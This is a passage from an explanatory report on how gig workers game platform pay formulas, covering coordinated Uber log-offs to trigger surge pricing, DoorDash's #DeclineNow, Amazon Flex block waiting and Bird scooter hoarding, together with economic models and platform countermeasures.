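In an example with two drivers, the base fare is $10, the maximum surge is $10 and there are 1.5 customers on average. If both drivers stay online, the fare is $10 and each has a 75% chance of a customer, so each expects $7.50. If one logs off, the formula gives a fare of $13.33. The driver who stayed online is certain to get a customer at that fare, while the one who logged off has only a 50% chance of getting one and expects $6.67. If both log off, the fare reaches $20. When they log back on together, each again has a 75% chance of a customer and expects $15.

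The first row of the table gives these results, and the others apply the same formula to more customers or a lower maximum surge.

| Average customers | Maximum surge | Stay online while the other is online | Log off while the other is online | Stay online while the other is offline | Log off while the other is offline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | $10 | $7.50 | $6.67 | $13.33 | $15.00 |
| 1.8 | $10 | $9.00 | $11.56 | $14.44 | $18.00 |
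| 1.5 | $5 | $7.50 | $5.83 | $11.67 | $11.25 |
| 1.8 | $5 | $9.00 | $9.78 | $12.22 | $13.50 |

With 1.5 customers and a $10 maximum, each driver does best by copying the other, so both staying online and both logging off are Nash equilibria. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after two hunters who can catch a stag together but only a hare alone. The drivers earn twice as much by logging off together, but each has to trust the other to do it. With these numbers, logging off is the better bet for a driver who thinks the other is more than one-third likely to log off too. Drivers sitting in the same car park can easily be that confident.

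With 1.8 customers for the two drivers, neither has to trust the other, because logging off pays more whatever the other does. There are nearly enough customers for both, so a driver who logs off will probably still get a passenger, at a higher fare.

### Whether a lower cap would help

Halving the maximum surge to $5 removes the log-off equilibrium when there are 1.5 customers. If one driver logs off, the other now earns $11.67 by staying online and only $11.25 by logging off too. Both would still earn more if they both logged off than if they both stayed online, but each has a reason to break the agreement, as in the prisoner's dilemma. With 1.8 customers, logging off remains the better choice under the lower cap, whatever the other driver does.

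The formula also gives the cap that is needed. Let *x* be the average number of customers minus one, which is also the chance that there is a customer left for the second driver. Both drivers logging off is an equilibrium only if the maximum surge is at least

base fare × (1 − *x*²) / (1 + *x*²).

With a $10 base fare, this threshold is a surge of $6 for 1.5 customers and $2.20 for 1.8. For two customers it is zero, so any surge makes logging off profitable. Only the ratio of the surge to the base fare matters. So with 1.5 customers and a $10 maximum surge, raising the base fare above $16.67 would work as well as capping the surge below $6, and drivers would much prefer it.

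Schröder and colleagues conclude that limiting the surge "is not an effective response". This is too broad, because a moderate cap works in their own model when customers are scarce. But the conclusion holds when demand is high, which is when a platform most needs surge pricing. A cap of $2.20 would stop the two drivers from gaming the fare, but it would also give drivers across town little reason to come.

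They add that a cap can backfire if riders react strongly to price. Suppose that two customers on average want a ride at $10, and that demand falls by 3% for every extra dollar, the highest rate they consider. If the surge is capped at $10, two drivers who both log off raise the fare to $20 but reduce demand to 1.4 customers, so each expects $14. Either could earn a certain $15 by staying online while the other logs off, so only one logs off. If the surge is capped at $5, both logging off gives a fare of $15 and 1.7 customers, or $12.75 each, while a driver who stays online alone earns $12.50. Both therefore log off, and the lower cap turns a partial shortage into a complete one.

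Uber limited the surge at Reagan National after the news reports. Prices recorded there on 4 June 2019 still show repeated surges between 7 p.m. and 3 a.m., nearly all peaking at about $10. If drivers were causing these surges, the cap had made log-offs less profitable but had not stopped them.

### Prices on 137 routes

Schröder and colleagues looked for the same pattern elsewhere. Between 31 May and 25 June 2019 they collected about 28 million Uber price estimates for 137 routes in 59 urban areas on six continents. They requested a new price for each route every 2 to 30 seconds for three to seven days. Most of the routes started at airports, convention centres or railway stations.

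Slow traffic explained the long surges at Reagan National during commuting hours, because each trip kept a driver busy for longer. But the evening surges happened when the roads were clear. Each lasted about 20 minutes, and they came at almost regular intervals.

Schröder and colleagues compared the surge fee with the number of seats on the planes that had landed, to check whether arriving passengers had caused the surges. On the evening of 4 June, the correlation was at most 0.31, where 1 would be a perfect match. Uber's premium service, Uber Black, had almost no surges that day. Both findings suggest that the number of available drivers was changing more than the number of passengers. Neither is conclusive, because seats are only a rough guide to how many people want an Uber, and the premium service has different customers.

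The weak correlation also casts some doubt on the account the driver gave on television. If drivers timed their log-offs to the planes, the surges should have followed the landings at least loosely. But a plane landed about every two minutes, so the drivers may have waited for a cluster of arrivals, or been less precise than the driver claimed.

For the other routes, the researchers had to rely mainly on price changes. They divided each surge fee by the base cost and measured how much the result changed from minute to minute. Small, slow changes reflected traffic, while large, sudden ones came from surge pricing. Routes in Warsaw, Montreal, Chicago, New York and Chennai had sudden changes about as large and as frequent as those at Reagan National. Brussels and Johannesburg had almost none.

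This shows that the price pattern is common, but not that drivers often log off together, because nobody counted the drivers online on any of the 137 routes. Schröder and colleagues write that they "do not know which, if any, of the observed peaks" were artificial, even at Reagan National, where drivers had admitted to the practice. They also tried to sort the locations by the number, height and duration of their surges, but could not clearly separate places with suspicious surges from places without them.

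Prices can also rise and fall repeatedly when no driver is gaming them. Yu and colleagues cite work by Daniel Freund and Garrett van Ryzin in which a platform causes these cycles just by switching between a high and a low price. The high price attracts drivers and deters riders, which ends the shortage. The platform then goes back to the low price, and the shortage returns.

A simulation by Schröder and colleagues, with 160 drivers and constant demand outside the rush hour, produces short, repeated surges like those at the airport. The simulated drivers log off whenever enough others are willing to join them and the fare is below the level that would earn the group the most. This makes log-offs a plausible cause, but the match in timing is weaker evidence than it looks because the researchers set a limit of 20 minutes on each driver's time offline, which is about how long the real surges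 lasted.

### Price cycles that leave drivers worse off

Yu and colleagues model drivers who repeatedly log off together throughout an evening in a larger area, such as a city centre. New drivers and riders arrive at a steady rate. At the balanced fare, riders take up drivers as fast as new drivers arrive, and the number of drivers left waiting is efficient. After any disturbance, the platform moves the fare back towards that level, but only at a limited speed. The drivers all log off when the fare falls to a certain level and log back in when it has climbed to a higher one.

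One example uses realistic amounts. Three drivers arrive each minute, along with 12 people who would take a ride if the price were low enough. A driver's time is worth $20 an hour, and the fare can change by $2 a minute. The balanced fare is $41.59, on top of a payment that covers the cost of the trip.

But the fare can also cycle indefinitely between $11.35 and $31.35. For ten minutes all the drivers are offline and the fare climbs by $20. The 75 drivers waiting by then log in together, and for the next ten minutes the fare falls as they pick up riders. When it reaches $11.35, the 45 drivers who still have no rider log off, and the cycle starts again.

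This strategy is a Nash equilibrium, because no driver can do better by leaving the group. While the others are offline, a driver who logs in alone has to accept riders from anywhere in the area and may face a long, unpaid drive to reach them. While the others are online and the fare is falling, a driver who logs off early has to wait for the next peak, and the higher fare doesn't make up for the lost time.

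Yet the drivers would all earn more if nobody logged off, since even the highest fare in the cycle is $10 below the balanced fare. Fares are this low because 60 drivers arrive in every 20-minute cycle, but all the rides have to take place in the ten minutes when drivers are online. That requires twice the usual number of riders per minute, and only low fares attract so many.

Yu and colleagues prove that every stable cycle of this kind lowers the drivers' total payoff if the market is dense enough, meaning that there are enough drivers to keep pick-up times short. The proof also requires a condition on the distribution of riders' willingness to pay, which several common distributions satisfy. In another of their examples, the drivers' total payoff falls by 78%. Riders as a group gain in that case, because those who get a ride pay less. But in the model, anyone who finds no driver leaves at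 once. In practice, some would wait, and their lost time would reduce the gain.

The equilibrium also depends on the layout of the area. Riders at an airport all wait at the same kerb, so a driver who logs in early does not face a long drive to the pick-up. This removes the main reason to stay offline while the fare rises, so drivers at Reagan National would have needed another reason to keep to the plan.

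### Price floors and slower prices

The low fares that hurt drivers also keep the cycle going, so a platform can break it by setting a minimum fare. Yu and colleagues show that, if the fare rises and falls at the same speed, the floor should be above the fare at which twice as many people as usual would take a ride. In the dollar example, that fare is $20.79. With any floor between $20.79 and $41.59, the drivers who build up during the offline phase can't all find riders during the online phase, so the cycle can't repeat.

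The proof covers only drivers who log off at one fixed fare and return at another. A group could coordinate in a more complicated way, but its members would need more than the surge shown in the app to know what to do. The model also assumes that riders and drivers arrive at constant rates and that the platform knows those rates. In practice, the balanced fare changes over an evening, so a floor that suits the rush hour could be too high at midnight and leave drivers without riders.

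Changing the fare more slowly would also help, but not enough. Drivers can profit from waiting offline whenever the fare rises faster than the value of their time. For a driver whose time is worth $20 an hour, that limit is about 33 cents a minute. At that rate, raising a fare by $10 would take half an hour, and by then most people leaving a concert would have found another way home. Yu and colleagues reject this approach as impractical.

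### Taking turns to stay offline

*Optimal Strategies in Platform Economies* (Tripathy, 2021) models a group of drivers who take turns going offline instead of all logging off at once. Each driver goes offline for a while after every trip, and the group shares its earnings equally. Because some members are always offline, the shortage and the surge are permanent in the model. The dissertation reports that researchers at Didi, China's dominant ride-hailing company, had seen drivers there coordinate their log-offs.

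In this model, the platform charges a higher fare when the drivers online are busy enough. Riders dislike both high fares and long waits. The example below uses Tripathy's formulas but keeps the number of drivers fixed, whereas in the full model higher earnings attract more drivers.

Suppose 50 drivers wait outside a concert hall and each can complete two trips an hour. Up to 120 people an hour might want a ride, and the most each would pay ranges evenly from nothing to $50. If every online driver were busy, the expected wait would deter riders as much as adding $12.50 to the fare. The fare is $12, rising to $25 when the online drivers are busy at least 80% of the time.

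With all 50 drivers online, the fare stays at $12. They complete an average of 74.5 trips an hour, and riders pay $894 in total. If 25 drivers are always offline, the other 25 are busy enough to keep the fare at $25. They complete only 40.4 trips an hour, which leaves 34 people without a ride, but the group earns more because riders pay $1,010.

Logging off together works only if riders are willing to wait. If a long wait puts them off twice as much, at most 13 drivers can stay online without ending the surge. Riders then pay $524 an hour, compared with $786 if all the drivers are online, so the group has no reason to log off. Tripathy finds that drivers also have no reason to log off when riders hardly mind waiting, because either the surge starts anyway or the higher fare would drive away too much business. Log-offs are therefore most likely where riders mind waiting moderately, which Tripathy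 associates with airports and concert venues, where people have few alternatives.

The platform may also gain from log-offs. If drivers receive the same share of every fare, the log-offs at the concert hall raise both the drivers' income and the platform's by 13%. In a numerical example, however, Tripathy assumes that drivers receive 80% of the ordinary fare and 90% of the surge fare. The concert-hall drivers' income then rises from $716 to $909 an hour, while the platform's falls from $179 to $101. Tripathy suggests that platforms may have done little about log-offs because they sometimes profit from them, but the model contains no evidence that any company acted on this motive.

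### Bonuses and freeze periods

For cases where log-offs hurt the platform, Tripathy considers two ways to stop them. One is a bonus on each trip for drivers who stayed online after their previous one. With the 80% and 90% shares, the bonus would have to be $2.60 a trip to match what the concert-hall drivers earn by logging off. Drivers would then receive $909 an hour while riders paid only $894 in fares, so the platform would lose money and would do better to tolerate the log-offs. In general, the bonus is worth paying only if riders spend at least as much in total when nobody logs off.

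The other remedy is a freeze period, during which a driver who has logged off can't log back in. It requires no payment, and if it is long enough, drivers can't return in time to keep the rotation going. But the right length depends on the tactic. A ten-minute freeze would have disrupted the drivers at Reagan National, who were offline for only a minute or two, but it would make no difference at the concert hall, where each turn offline lasts about 37 minutes.

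A long freeze would also punish drivers who log off to eat or use the toilet. Tripathy therefore recommends the shortest period that works, though the model does not include the harm to honest drivers. It also leaves out the possibility that drivers get round the freeze by working for a rival app in the meantime, or by staying logged in and refusing requests.

*Hiding in plain sight* (Bai, Heese and Tripathy, 2023), a later paper by the same group, lets the platform choose its fares and driver pay in advance instead of taking them as given. It finds that log-offs can substantially harm the platform and customers, especially when many people want rides and few drivers are nearby. The dissertation had found less of a threat at high demand. The results probably differ because a platform that has already chosen the most profitable fares has little to gain when drivers force it to change them.

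Bai and colleagues test a bonus policy and a fully optimized one. Under both, drivers' total earnings rise with the number available, so the group never gains by having some members log off. In the concert hall example, by contrast, 25 drivers online earn more in total than 50 do. The bonus policy often does nearly as well as the optimal one. Bai and colleagues also advise platforms to set prices as if every driver might collude, since this costs little if drivers are honest, while ignoring widespread collusion can be expensive.

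### Why the models disagree about drivers' pay

Log-offs raise drivers' earnings in two of these models and lower them in the third. The results are compatible because the models differ in what drivers would earn otherwise and in what happens to the fare when they return.

| Model | Fare if nobody logs off | Fare after drivers return | Effect on drivers' earnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schröder and colleagues, two drivers | Base fare with no surge | Stays high until they have accepted customers | Higher if both log off and riders hardly react to the fare |
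| Yu and colleagues | Fare that balances riders and drivers | Falls while they work through the backlog | Lower in dense markets |
| Tripathy | Fixed ordinary fare | Stays high because others remain offline | Higher whenever the group chooses to log off |

Yu and colleagues compare the cycle with the best fare the platform could set for riders and drivers together. If the usual fare is well below that level, as the drivers at Reagan National believed, their result does not rule out a gain from the cycle. In Tripathy's model, the group of drivers can't reduce its earnings by logging off, because it does so only when its earnings would rise and no member ever breaks the agreement.

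Of the three, the two-driver game is closest to what drivers described at the airport. The drivers there were in one place, logged off briefly and logged back on to a higher fare that lasted long enough for them to accept a ride. But the game assumes at least one customer for every two drivers. The car park held more than 100 drivers, some of whom had waited for hours, so customers were probably much scarcer than that. If so, a driver who logged off risked losing a ride to anyone who stayed online. The drivers did have the advantage, which the game leaves out, that they could see one another and repeated the log-off several times a night, so anyone who stayed online might have had to face the others an hour later.

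A higher fare per ride also does not necessarily mean higher pay per hour. If surges make the airport more profitable, more drivers will come and each will wait longer for a customer. No published earnings records show whether the drivers at Reagan National earned more by logging off together.

### Whether log-offs still work

Schröder and colleagues' price records are from 2019, and no public test since then appears to have measured how a group log-off affects the fare. Fares may now follow the number of drivers less closely. A Consumer Reports investigation found that Uber and Lyft often charged people significantly different prices for the same ride at about the same time. On one route in Minneapolis the difference was 50%, according to the Office of Rep. Pramila Jayapal's *Monopoly Busters Caucus Co-Chairs Press Uber and Lyft*.

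If two people request the same ride at the same moment, the number of drivers online is the same for both, so it cannot explain why one pays more. Uber and Lyft disputed Consumer Reports' methods and conclusions, pointed to real-time market conditions, and said they do not personalize base fares. Consumer Reports replied that it was questioning whether market forces alone could explain the differences.

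The investigation did not test log-offs, and supply may still affect part of the fare. But the less a fare depends on how many drivers are online, the harder it is for a group to tell whether logging off raised it. Drivers gain from a higher fare only if their pay rises with it.

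## Ride and delivery pay: refusing or delaying work until the formula offers more

Some drivers log off together to change the algorithm's count of available drivers, while others exploit the pay formula without changing that count. A platform that treats its workers as contractors has to let them turn jobs down, so they can accept only the jobs that the formula overpays, or wait for the pay on a job to rise before taking it.

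Turning down bad work is not in itself gaming. A courier who refuses a $3 order because the petrol would cost $4 is acting as any contractor would. But surge pay is meant to bring drivers to people who can't find a ride. A driver who stays in the surge area and refuses short trips until a long one comes along collects the higher rate while some of those people keep waiting.

### Which trips are worth declining

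Ride-hailing platforms long paid surge as a multiple, so at "1.6x" every trip from the area paid 60% more than usual. *Driver Surge Pricing* (Garg and Nazerzadeh, 2021) shows that this can make some trips worth declining. The work informed Uber's switch to additive surge, which adds the same sum to every trip, with an adjustment for very long ones. Nazerzadeh worked at both Uber and the University of Southern California.

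The model has one driver in a market that switches at random between surge and normal periods. The driver knows the length and pay of each trip on offer and can decline it without penalty. The pay depends on whether there was a surge when the trip began, even if the surge ends during the trip. The driver wants the highest average earnings per hour, counting waiting time.

Without surges, a constant rate per minute would be incentive compatible, because a driver who refused short trips to wait for long ones would lose as much in unpaid waiting as the long trips gained. With surges, each trip also affects whether the driver is free while the higher rate lasts. Under multiplicative surge pricing, a driver may do best to decline short trips during a surge, because there may be time to start only one more trip before it ends, and a long trip earns the higher rate for longer. In normal periods,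 a driver may do better to decline long trips, because those can keep the driver busy through the next surge.

Suppose ordinary trips pay 50 cents a minute, or 40 cents a minute once waiting time is included. A surge has doubled the rate and will last ten more minutes. The app offers a driver a 10-minute trip. If the driver declines it, the app will offer a 40-minute trip five minutes later.

The doubled rate adds $5 to the short trip and $20 to the long one. If short and long trips are equally common, adding $12.50 to each would cost the platform the same. The last two columns show what the driver earns over the next 45 minutes. A driver who takes the short trip then earns $14 from 35 minutes of ordinary work.

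| Surge rule | Pay for short trip | Pay for long trip | Accept the short trip | Decline it and take the long one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubles the rate | $10.00 | $40.00 | $24.00 | $40.00 |
| Adds $12.50 | $17.50 | $32.50 | $31.50 | $32.50 |

A driver who declines the short trip may get no other offer before the surge ends, and would then earn only the $14. If the surge doubles the rate, declining earns more on average when the chance of a long trip is above 38%. If the surge instead adds $12.50, the chance has to be above 95%.

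The fixed sum does less to stop drivers from refusing trips in normal periods. Five minutes before a concert ends, a 40-minute trip pays $20. Five minutes later, the same trip pays $32.50 under the additive rule and $40 under the multiplicative one. A driver who knows when the concert ends has a good reason to decline the early trip under either rule.

Garg and Nazerzadeh derive a payment that makes every trip worth accepting. For a trip of length *t*, it is

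*m* × *t* + *z* × *q*(*t*),

where *q*(*t*) is the probability that the market will be in the other state when the trip ends. The platform sets *m* and *z* separately for surge and normal periods. If the current state ends at rate *a* and the other state ends at rate *b*,

*q*(*t*) = *a* / (*a* + *b*) × (1 − e^(−(*a* + *b*)*t*)).

During a surge, the second term compensates the driver for the surge time that the trip uses up. If surges last 15 minutes on average and normal periods last an hour, the chance that a trip that starts in a surge will end in a normal period is 45% for a 10-minute trip and 77% for a 40-minute one, and it never exceeds 80%. The second term rises quickly and then levels off, so a fixed sum approximates it well. In normal periods, the payment must instead give long trips more per minute than short ones.

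If surges pay far more than normal periods, drivers will wait for a surge however ordinary trips are paid. A fixed sum of the wrong size can compensate drivers for very short trips but not for medium-length ones, so they gain by declining the latter. When a surge lasts most of the day, multiplicative pay works better than a fixed sum because the market hardly changes during a trip.

To see whether this matters in practice, Garg and Nazerzadeh analyzed 503,383 trips by 3,811 drivers for RideAustin, a nonprofit service in Texas, from February to April 2017. RideAustin paid a multiplicative surge. For each trip, they looked for a second driver who had just finished a trip nearby and was still free, and compared what the two drivers earned over the next 90 minutes. They used the difference to estimate how much the trip was worth. They then recalculated everyone's pay with an additive surge that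 cost the same in total.

Under RideAustin's actual rule, only trips of above-median length became more valuable as the surge rose. Even in a high surge, drivers would often have earned more by refusing short trips. In the recalculation using the additive rule, trips of every length became more valuable, and a high surge raised the value of short trips by about $15 an hour compared with the actual rule. But no driver in the data worked under additive surge, so the recalculation can't show how drivers would have responded to it. The records also contain only completed trips, not those that drivers refused.

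### Pay that rises until somebody accepts

Some platforms raise the offer on an untaken job until a worker accepts it. This is the reverse of a Dutch auction, in which the auctioneer starts with a high price and lowers it until a buyer accepts. The platform can find someone willing to do an unpopular job this way without knowing anyone's costs, but a worker who would accept the first offer may gain by waiting for the second.

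Let *g* be what the worker would clear by accepting now, *d* the expected rise, and *o* what the worker would clear from other work if somebody else took the job first. If *p* is the chance that the job is still there after the rise, waiting pays when

*p* > (*g* − *o*) / (*g* + *d* − *o*).

*How Much Do Amazon Flex Drivers Make?*, a guide by Gridwise, which sells software to drivers, gives the example of a four-hour delivery shift that starts at $84 and rises to $99 if nobody claims it. Before petrol and other costs, a driver with no other work should wait only if the chance of getting the shift at $99 is above 85%. If the driver could do other work worth $60 after missing the shift, a 62% chance is enough.

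Such odds are unrealistic with even a few rivals. If five other drivers can see the shift and each decides independently, an 85% chance that all five wait requires each to be 97% likely to wait. Waiting alone therefore suits people in quiet areas and people with something else to do. Other drivers need to coordinate as a group, and each member can gain by accepting just before the others do.

How a platform allocates jobs also matters. When a driver refuses a job, DoorDash gives the higher offer to a different driver. On Amazon Flex, anyone who can see a shift may claim it at the new price. People who charged scooters for Bird could take a scooter home first and claim it later, which removed most of the competition.

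### DoorDash: declining orders under $7

Dave Levy and Nikos Kanelopoulos, who delivered for DoorDash in Pennsylvania's Lehigh Valley, founded #DeclineNow. Bloomberg News' *DoorDash drivers game algorithm to increase pay* (2021) reports that they started the campaign's Facebook group in October 2019. Their $7 minimum for accepting an order was more than double DoorDash's $3 floor. By April 2021 the group had 40,000 members, and Levy was rejecting about 99% of the orders he was offered.

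A driver who declines alone does not receive the raise, but may be free when a better order comes. To raise pay in general, many drivers have to decline the same order. If each refusal adds 25 cents, an order that starts at $3.50 needs 14 refusals to reach $7. If half the drivers belong to the group and the rest accept anything, the chance of 14 straight refusals is 1 in 16,384. Even if 90% belong, the chance is only 23%. In a small market like the Lehigh Valley, the founders had a better chance of recruiting most of the drivers.

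The group's moderators suspended members who questioned the $7 minimum. "It has to be all of us, or it doesn't work," said Josie Lindström, a former moderator who claimed to have suspended hundreds of people and later left over the toxic atmosphere. Other drivers objected that a single minimum made no sense because costs and order numbers varied from place to place. Veena Dubal, a law professor who studies gig work, pointed out that DoorDash kept using bonuses to recruit new drivers, and that these newcomers would not know about the plan.

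Members said the campaign had raised pay across the country, but Bloomberg News found no reliable way to measure its effect. Vice's *Organized DoorDash Drivers' #DeclineNow Strategy Is Driving Up Their Pay* describes an informal test by a drivers' Facebook page. Over about nine hours, drivers who chose their orders made $21.15 an hour before expenses, compared with $12.41 for drivers who accepted everything. Selective drivers also earned nearly twice as much per mile. This small test is weak evidence that choosing orders pays more, and it cannot show that refusals raised DoorDash's offers. The orders that selective drivers turned down may simply have gone to less selective drivers.

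DoorDash replied that drivers were always free to reject orders, but that coordinated refusals slowed deliveries. In the example above, if each driver took 30 seconds to refuse, the customer would wait an extra seven minutes before a driver set off for the restaurant.

DoorDash still offers higher base pay for orders that are less popular with drivers, the feature the campaign relied on. *How Dasher Pay Works*, a DoorDash help page that also covers a fuel supplement introduced in 2026, lists base pay of $2 to more than $10 an order, depending on time, distance and "desirability". The campaign may have raised pay on individual orders, but the minimum has fallen. In KQED's *Why some DoorDash drivers are on strike*, drivers complained that DoorDash had lowered it from $3 to $2.

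### Amazon Flex: waiting for a better rate

Amazon Flex pays people to deliver parcels and groceries in their own cars. It offers most of the work in blocks, which are shifts that typically last three to five hours and appear in the app up to three days ahead. Most blocks go to whoever claims them first.

According to Ridesharing Driver, a blog for gig drivers, the pay for an unclaimed block may rise as its start time approaches, so drivers watch the list and wait. NBC Los Angeles reported that in March 2022, base pay was about $18 an hour and higher-rate blocks paid up to $35. The highest offer that Ridesharing Driver found was $242 for five hours, or about $48 an hour.

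Amazon's guides, Amazon Flex (2023) and Amazon Flex (2024), instead attribute the increases to customer demand and do not mention unclaimed blocks. The difference matters to drivers deciding whether to wait, because holding back as a group raises pay only if pay depends on the number of unclaimed blocks. Both explanations may be true, since blocks are more likely to go unclaimed when there are more of them.

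Waiting fails in many places. Scott Dueringer, a part-time driver in Florida, told NBC Los Angeles that he was taking only the higher-paid blocks but that they were "few and far between". On a second page about higher rates, Ridesharing Driver quotes a driver who would have gone two weeks without work by always waiting. Some drivers struggled to get any block. A Bloomberg report from San Francisco describes a crowd of them in a warehouse break room, repeatedly refreshing the list.

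Amazon has no published penalty for waiting, but it has made some offers less open to competition. It reserves certain blocks for one driver for a set time. It also sends "instant offers", mostly for grocery deliveries that start at once, to one driver at a time. That driver has at most 60 seconds to accept, so cannot wait for the price to rise. Amazon has put more public effort into stopping software that claims blocks automatically, and Amazon Flex (2025) reports that such claims fell by more than 98% in a year.

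Amazon Flex's *Earn more with every delivery* still advertises a general pay range of $18 to $25 an hour, the same as NBC Los Angeles reported in 2022.

In Seattle, a city law can remove the gain from waiting for a higher offer. Amazon Flex's *Seattle’s App-Based Worker Minimum Payment Ordinance (ABWMP)* gives the rates for 2026. For each block that the law covers, a driver must receive at least 47 cents per minute of working time plus 80 cents per mile, or $5.34 if that is more. If the offer was lower, Amazon pays the difference. If a driver accepted Gridwise's $84 block in Seattle, worked the full four hours and drove 40 miles, the legal minimum would be $144.80. A driver who waited until the offer reached $108 would receive the same amount for the same block.

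### Bird: keeping scooters indoors until the bounty rises

In 2018 the scooter-rental company Bird paid people to collect its electric scooters in the evening, charge them at home, and put them back on the street by 7 a.m. An app showed these chargers where the scooters were and how much Bird would pay for each one. Vice's *The Gig Economy Workers Who Power the Scooter Ridesharing Craze* gives a range of $5 to $20, with more for scooters that were hard to retrieve. Molck (2019) reported in *The Underbelly of Charging Bird Scooters* that in Louisville the payment started at $5 and rose through the night if nobody collected the scooter.

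To claim a bounty, a charger had to "capture" the scooter in the app, which unlocked its wheels and removed it from the map. Hoarders delayed this step to get a higher bounty. *The Thrill of the Bird Hunt* (Bloomberg Opinion, 2018), by a columnist who worked as a charger in Los Angeles, describes how a few people in the neighbourhood carried scooters indoors with the wheels locked, or rented them just long enough to get them inside. They plugged the scooters in at once but did not capture them until the early hours. The bounty rose from $5 to at least $7 after about 11 p.m., so a person with ten scooters made at least $20 more a night for the same work.

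An honest charger could also wait for a higher bounty, but only where there was little competition. In the San Diego Reader's *Bird lowers bounty price to $3*, Josh Fabean, who worked in Kansas City soon after Bird arrived there, said he usually collected scooters at 3 a.m. for $10 each. In an area with many chargers, someone else would have taken them by then. Hoarders tried to prevent this by locking scooters indoors, but it didn't always work. One charger told Vice that other chargers had twice come into the house and taken scooters.

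Bird's map went on showing hoarded scooters as uncollected, so hoarders did not need to change the company's data. Anyone who went looking for one of these scooters found only an apartment building. The columnist lost several evenings to such searches and to faulty location data, and earned $168.73 from 32 scooters over 13 days. Riders could not use scooters that hoarders had taken in early.

Bird told Vice that it had heard some reports of hoarding and was working to keep scooters available. In September 2018 it cut the minimum bounty in San Diego from $5 to $3, though it did not present the cut as a measure against hoarding. A charger there said that $5 offers now appeared only after midnight. Waiting therefore still added $2, so the cut would have been a poor way to discourage hoarding. Some chargers called a boycott, and the streets filled with $3 scooters that others were happy to collect.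 Andrew Stutz, who could fit dozens in his truck and also worked for the rival company Lime, kept collecting scooters and doubted that a boycott would affect prices.

During the Covid pandemic, Bird abandoned the bounty. The Rideshare Guy's *Manage A Fleet Of Birds* describes the replacement, in which local contractors called fleet managers each look after a particular set of scooters, usually 50 to 100. Managers started on about 35% to 40% of what riders paid and could reach 66%. Hoarding was no longer rewarded, because a manager who kept a scooter indoors would lose that income. It also no longer harmed other chargers, because nobody else was competing to collect the same scooters.

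It also moved more of the risk to the contractor. Managers owed Bird money for lost, stolen or damaged scooters, and they earned less when people rode less. Smart Cities Dive reported allegations that the scheme had drawn people into thousands of dollars of debt, but it also interviewed managers who were doing well, including one who was making $2,000 to $5,000 a week and had not taken a day off in months. Bird kept the arrangement for years. KBZK's *Bye-bye, Birds* includes an interview with the fleet manager in Great Falls, Montana, from when Bird left the town after nearly four years.

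### Rewards for accepting more orders

Few platforms can give each worker a territory, because a food order lasts less than an hour and may come from anywhere. DoorDash instead gives drivers a reason to accept orders they would otherwise refuse. At the time of #DeclineNow, drivers who accepted at least 70% of offers and met some other conditions became "Top Dashers", who got priority for new orders and could work when the app was limiting the number of drivers.

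DoorDash's *Overall Dasher Rating* describes the newer system in most of the United States. Drivers earn points for their acceptance rate, completion rate, customer rating, punctuality, order quality and number of recent deliveries. Their total places them in the Silver, Gold or Platinum tier, or in no tier. Platinum drivers have first priority on all offers, followed by Gold and then Silver. Drivers in higher tiers are also more likely to see the orders that pay best, including tips. In New York, only Gold and Platinum drivers can get a weekly bonus, according to DoorDash's *New York City Dasher Rewards Program*.

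Refusing an order used to lose a driver only that order, but it can now also reduce the quality of later offers. Customers with unattractive orders should therefore get a driver sooner, while drivers do some work at a loss in the hope of better work later. Drivers cannot all benefit, because priority for one means a longer wait for another. If every driver reached Platinum, they would all be accepting poor orders and none would have priority.

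Drivers may also be able to exploit DoorDash's tiers. A driver who completes 200 deliveries in a row while at Platinum earns a pass for another week of Platinum benefits, which remain even if the driver's ratings fall. The driver can use the pass only after dropping to Gold or Silver. Someone could therefore accept nearly every order for 200 deliveries, then refuse low-paying orders for a week without losing priority, even though the tiers discourage such selective acceptance.

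DoorDash also runs promotions that pay extra for accepting and completing several offers in a row. Under its access policy, which Colorado's labour department has published, drivers may decline any offer, such as a $3 order, but DoorDash can close the account of a driver who is "gaming or manipulating" a pay promotion. That may include arranging one's work to exploit a bonus.

### Showing or hiding what a job pays

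An upfront offer shows the pay and main details of a job before the worker accepts it. This helps workers avoid jobs that would lose them money, but it also helps them pick out the jobs that the formula overpays. Garg and Nazerzadeh note that ride-hailing drivers often could not see a trip's destination until they had picked up the passenger. Some phoned ahead to ask, or cancelled at the kerb, which was worse for the passenger than an early refusal. By January 2020, Uber was showing drivers in California the destination and estimated pay. Garg and Nazerzadeh see incentive-compatible pay as a step towards showing drivers these details more widely, because a platform has less reason to hide a trip's length if trips of every length are worth accepting.

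In 2019, under public pressure, DoorDash stopped using customers' tips to reduce its own contribution to drivers' pay, according to *DoorDash's New Tipping Policy Has Increased Driver Pay* (Abril, 2019). Tips now come on top of base pay, but the app shows drivers only a guaranteed minimum for each order. Vice gives the example of a $13 offer that paid $20. DoorDash told its drivers that hiding the full amount was fairer because it gave more of them a chance at valuable orders. It told NPR, in a report carried by KQED, that it hid part of large tips because many drivers would otherwise repeatedly decline other deliveries.

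Hiding the full tip makes a valuable order harder to distinguish from an average one, so fewer drivers hold out for it. Drivers also accept work without knowing what it pays, and customers who tip generously in the hope of faster service get less for their money. The newer tiers partly undo this concealment, because an icon now marks the offers that drivers receive through their priority for high-paying orders.

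Paying by the minute is another way to make orders more alike. In *Your Door to Reliable Paydays*, DoorDash lets drivers choose a guaranteed hourly rate for the time they spend on deliveries. As in Garg and Nazerzadeh's market without surges, a driver on this rate gains nothing in base pay by choosing longer or shorter orders. But tips still make some orders better than others, and a driver paid by the minute has less reason to hurry.

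### Different pay for different workers

A group can enforce a $7 minimum only if its members know what the platform is offering, which is harder when offers differ between workers. According to DoorDash's help page, promotions can vary by place, time and how new a driver is, and "select" drivers receive extra pay at busy times. Dubal described bonuses for newcomers as an obstacle to #DeclineNow. A new driver who receives a $4 bonus on a $3 order has no reason to refuse it, even if everyone else is offered only the $3.

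Individually set pay can also save a platform money. When a public price rises, everyone who waits benefits. If the platform can predict who will accept $84, it can offer that person $84 and keep the $99 for somebody who would refuse. DoorDash does not say that it does this, and a bonus for new drivers may just be a recruitment cost. But workers who see only their own offers cannot check. They may receive different amounts for the same work, and they cannot compare offers to see whether theirs is low.

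Customers may get a driver sooner if the platform spends its bonuses on the workers most likely to respond, but they may wait longer if workers suspect that others are getting more and refuse offers to find out.

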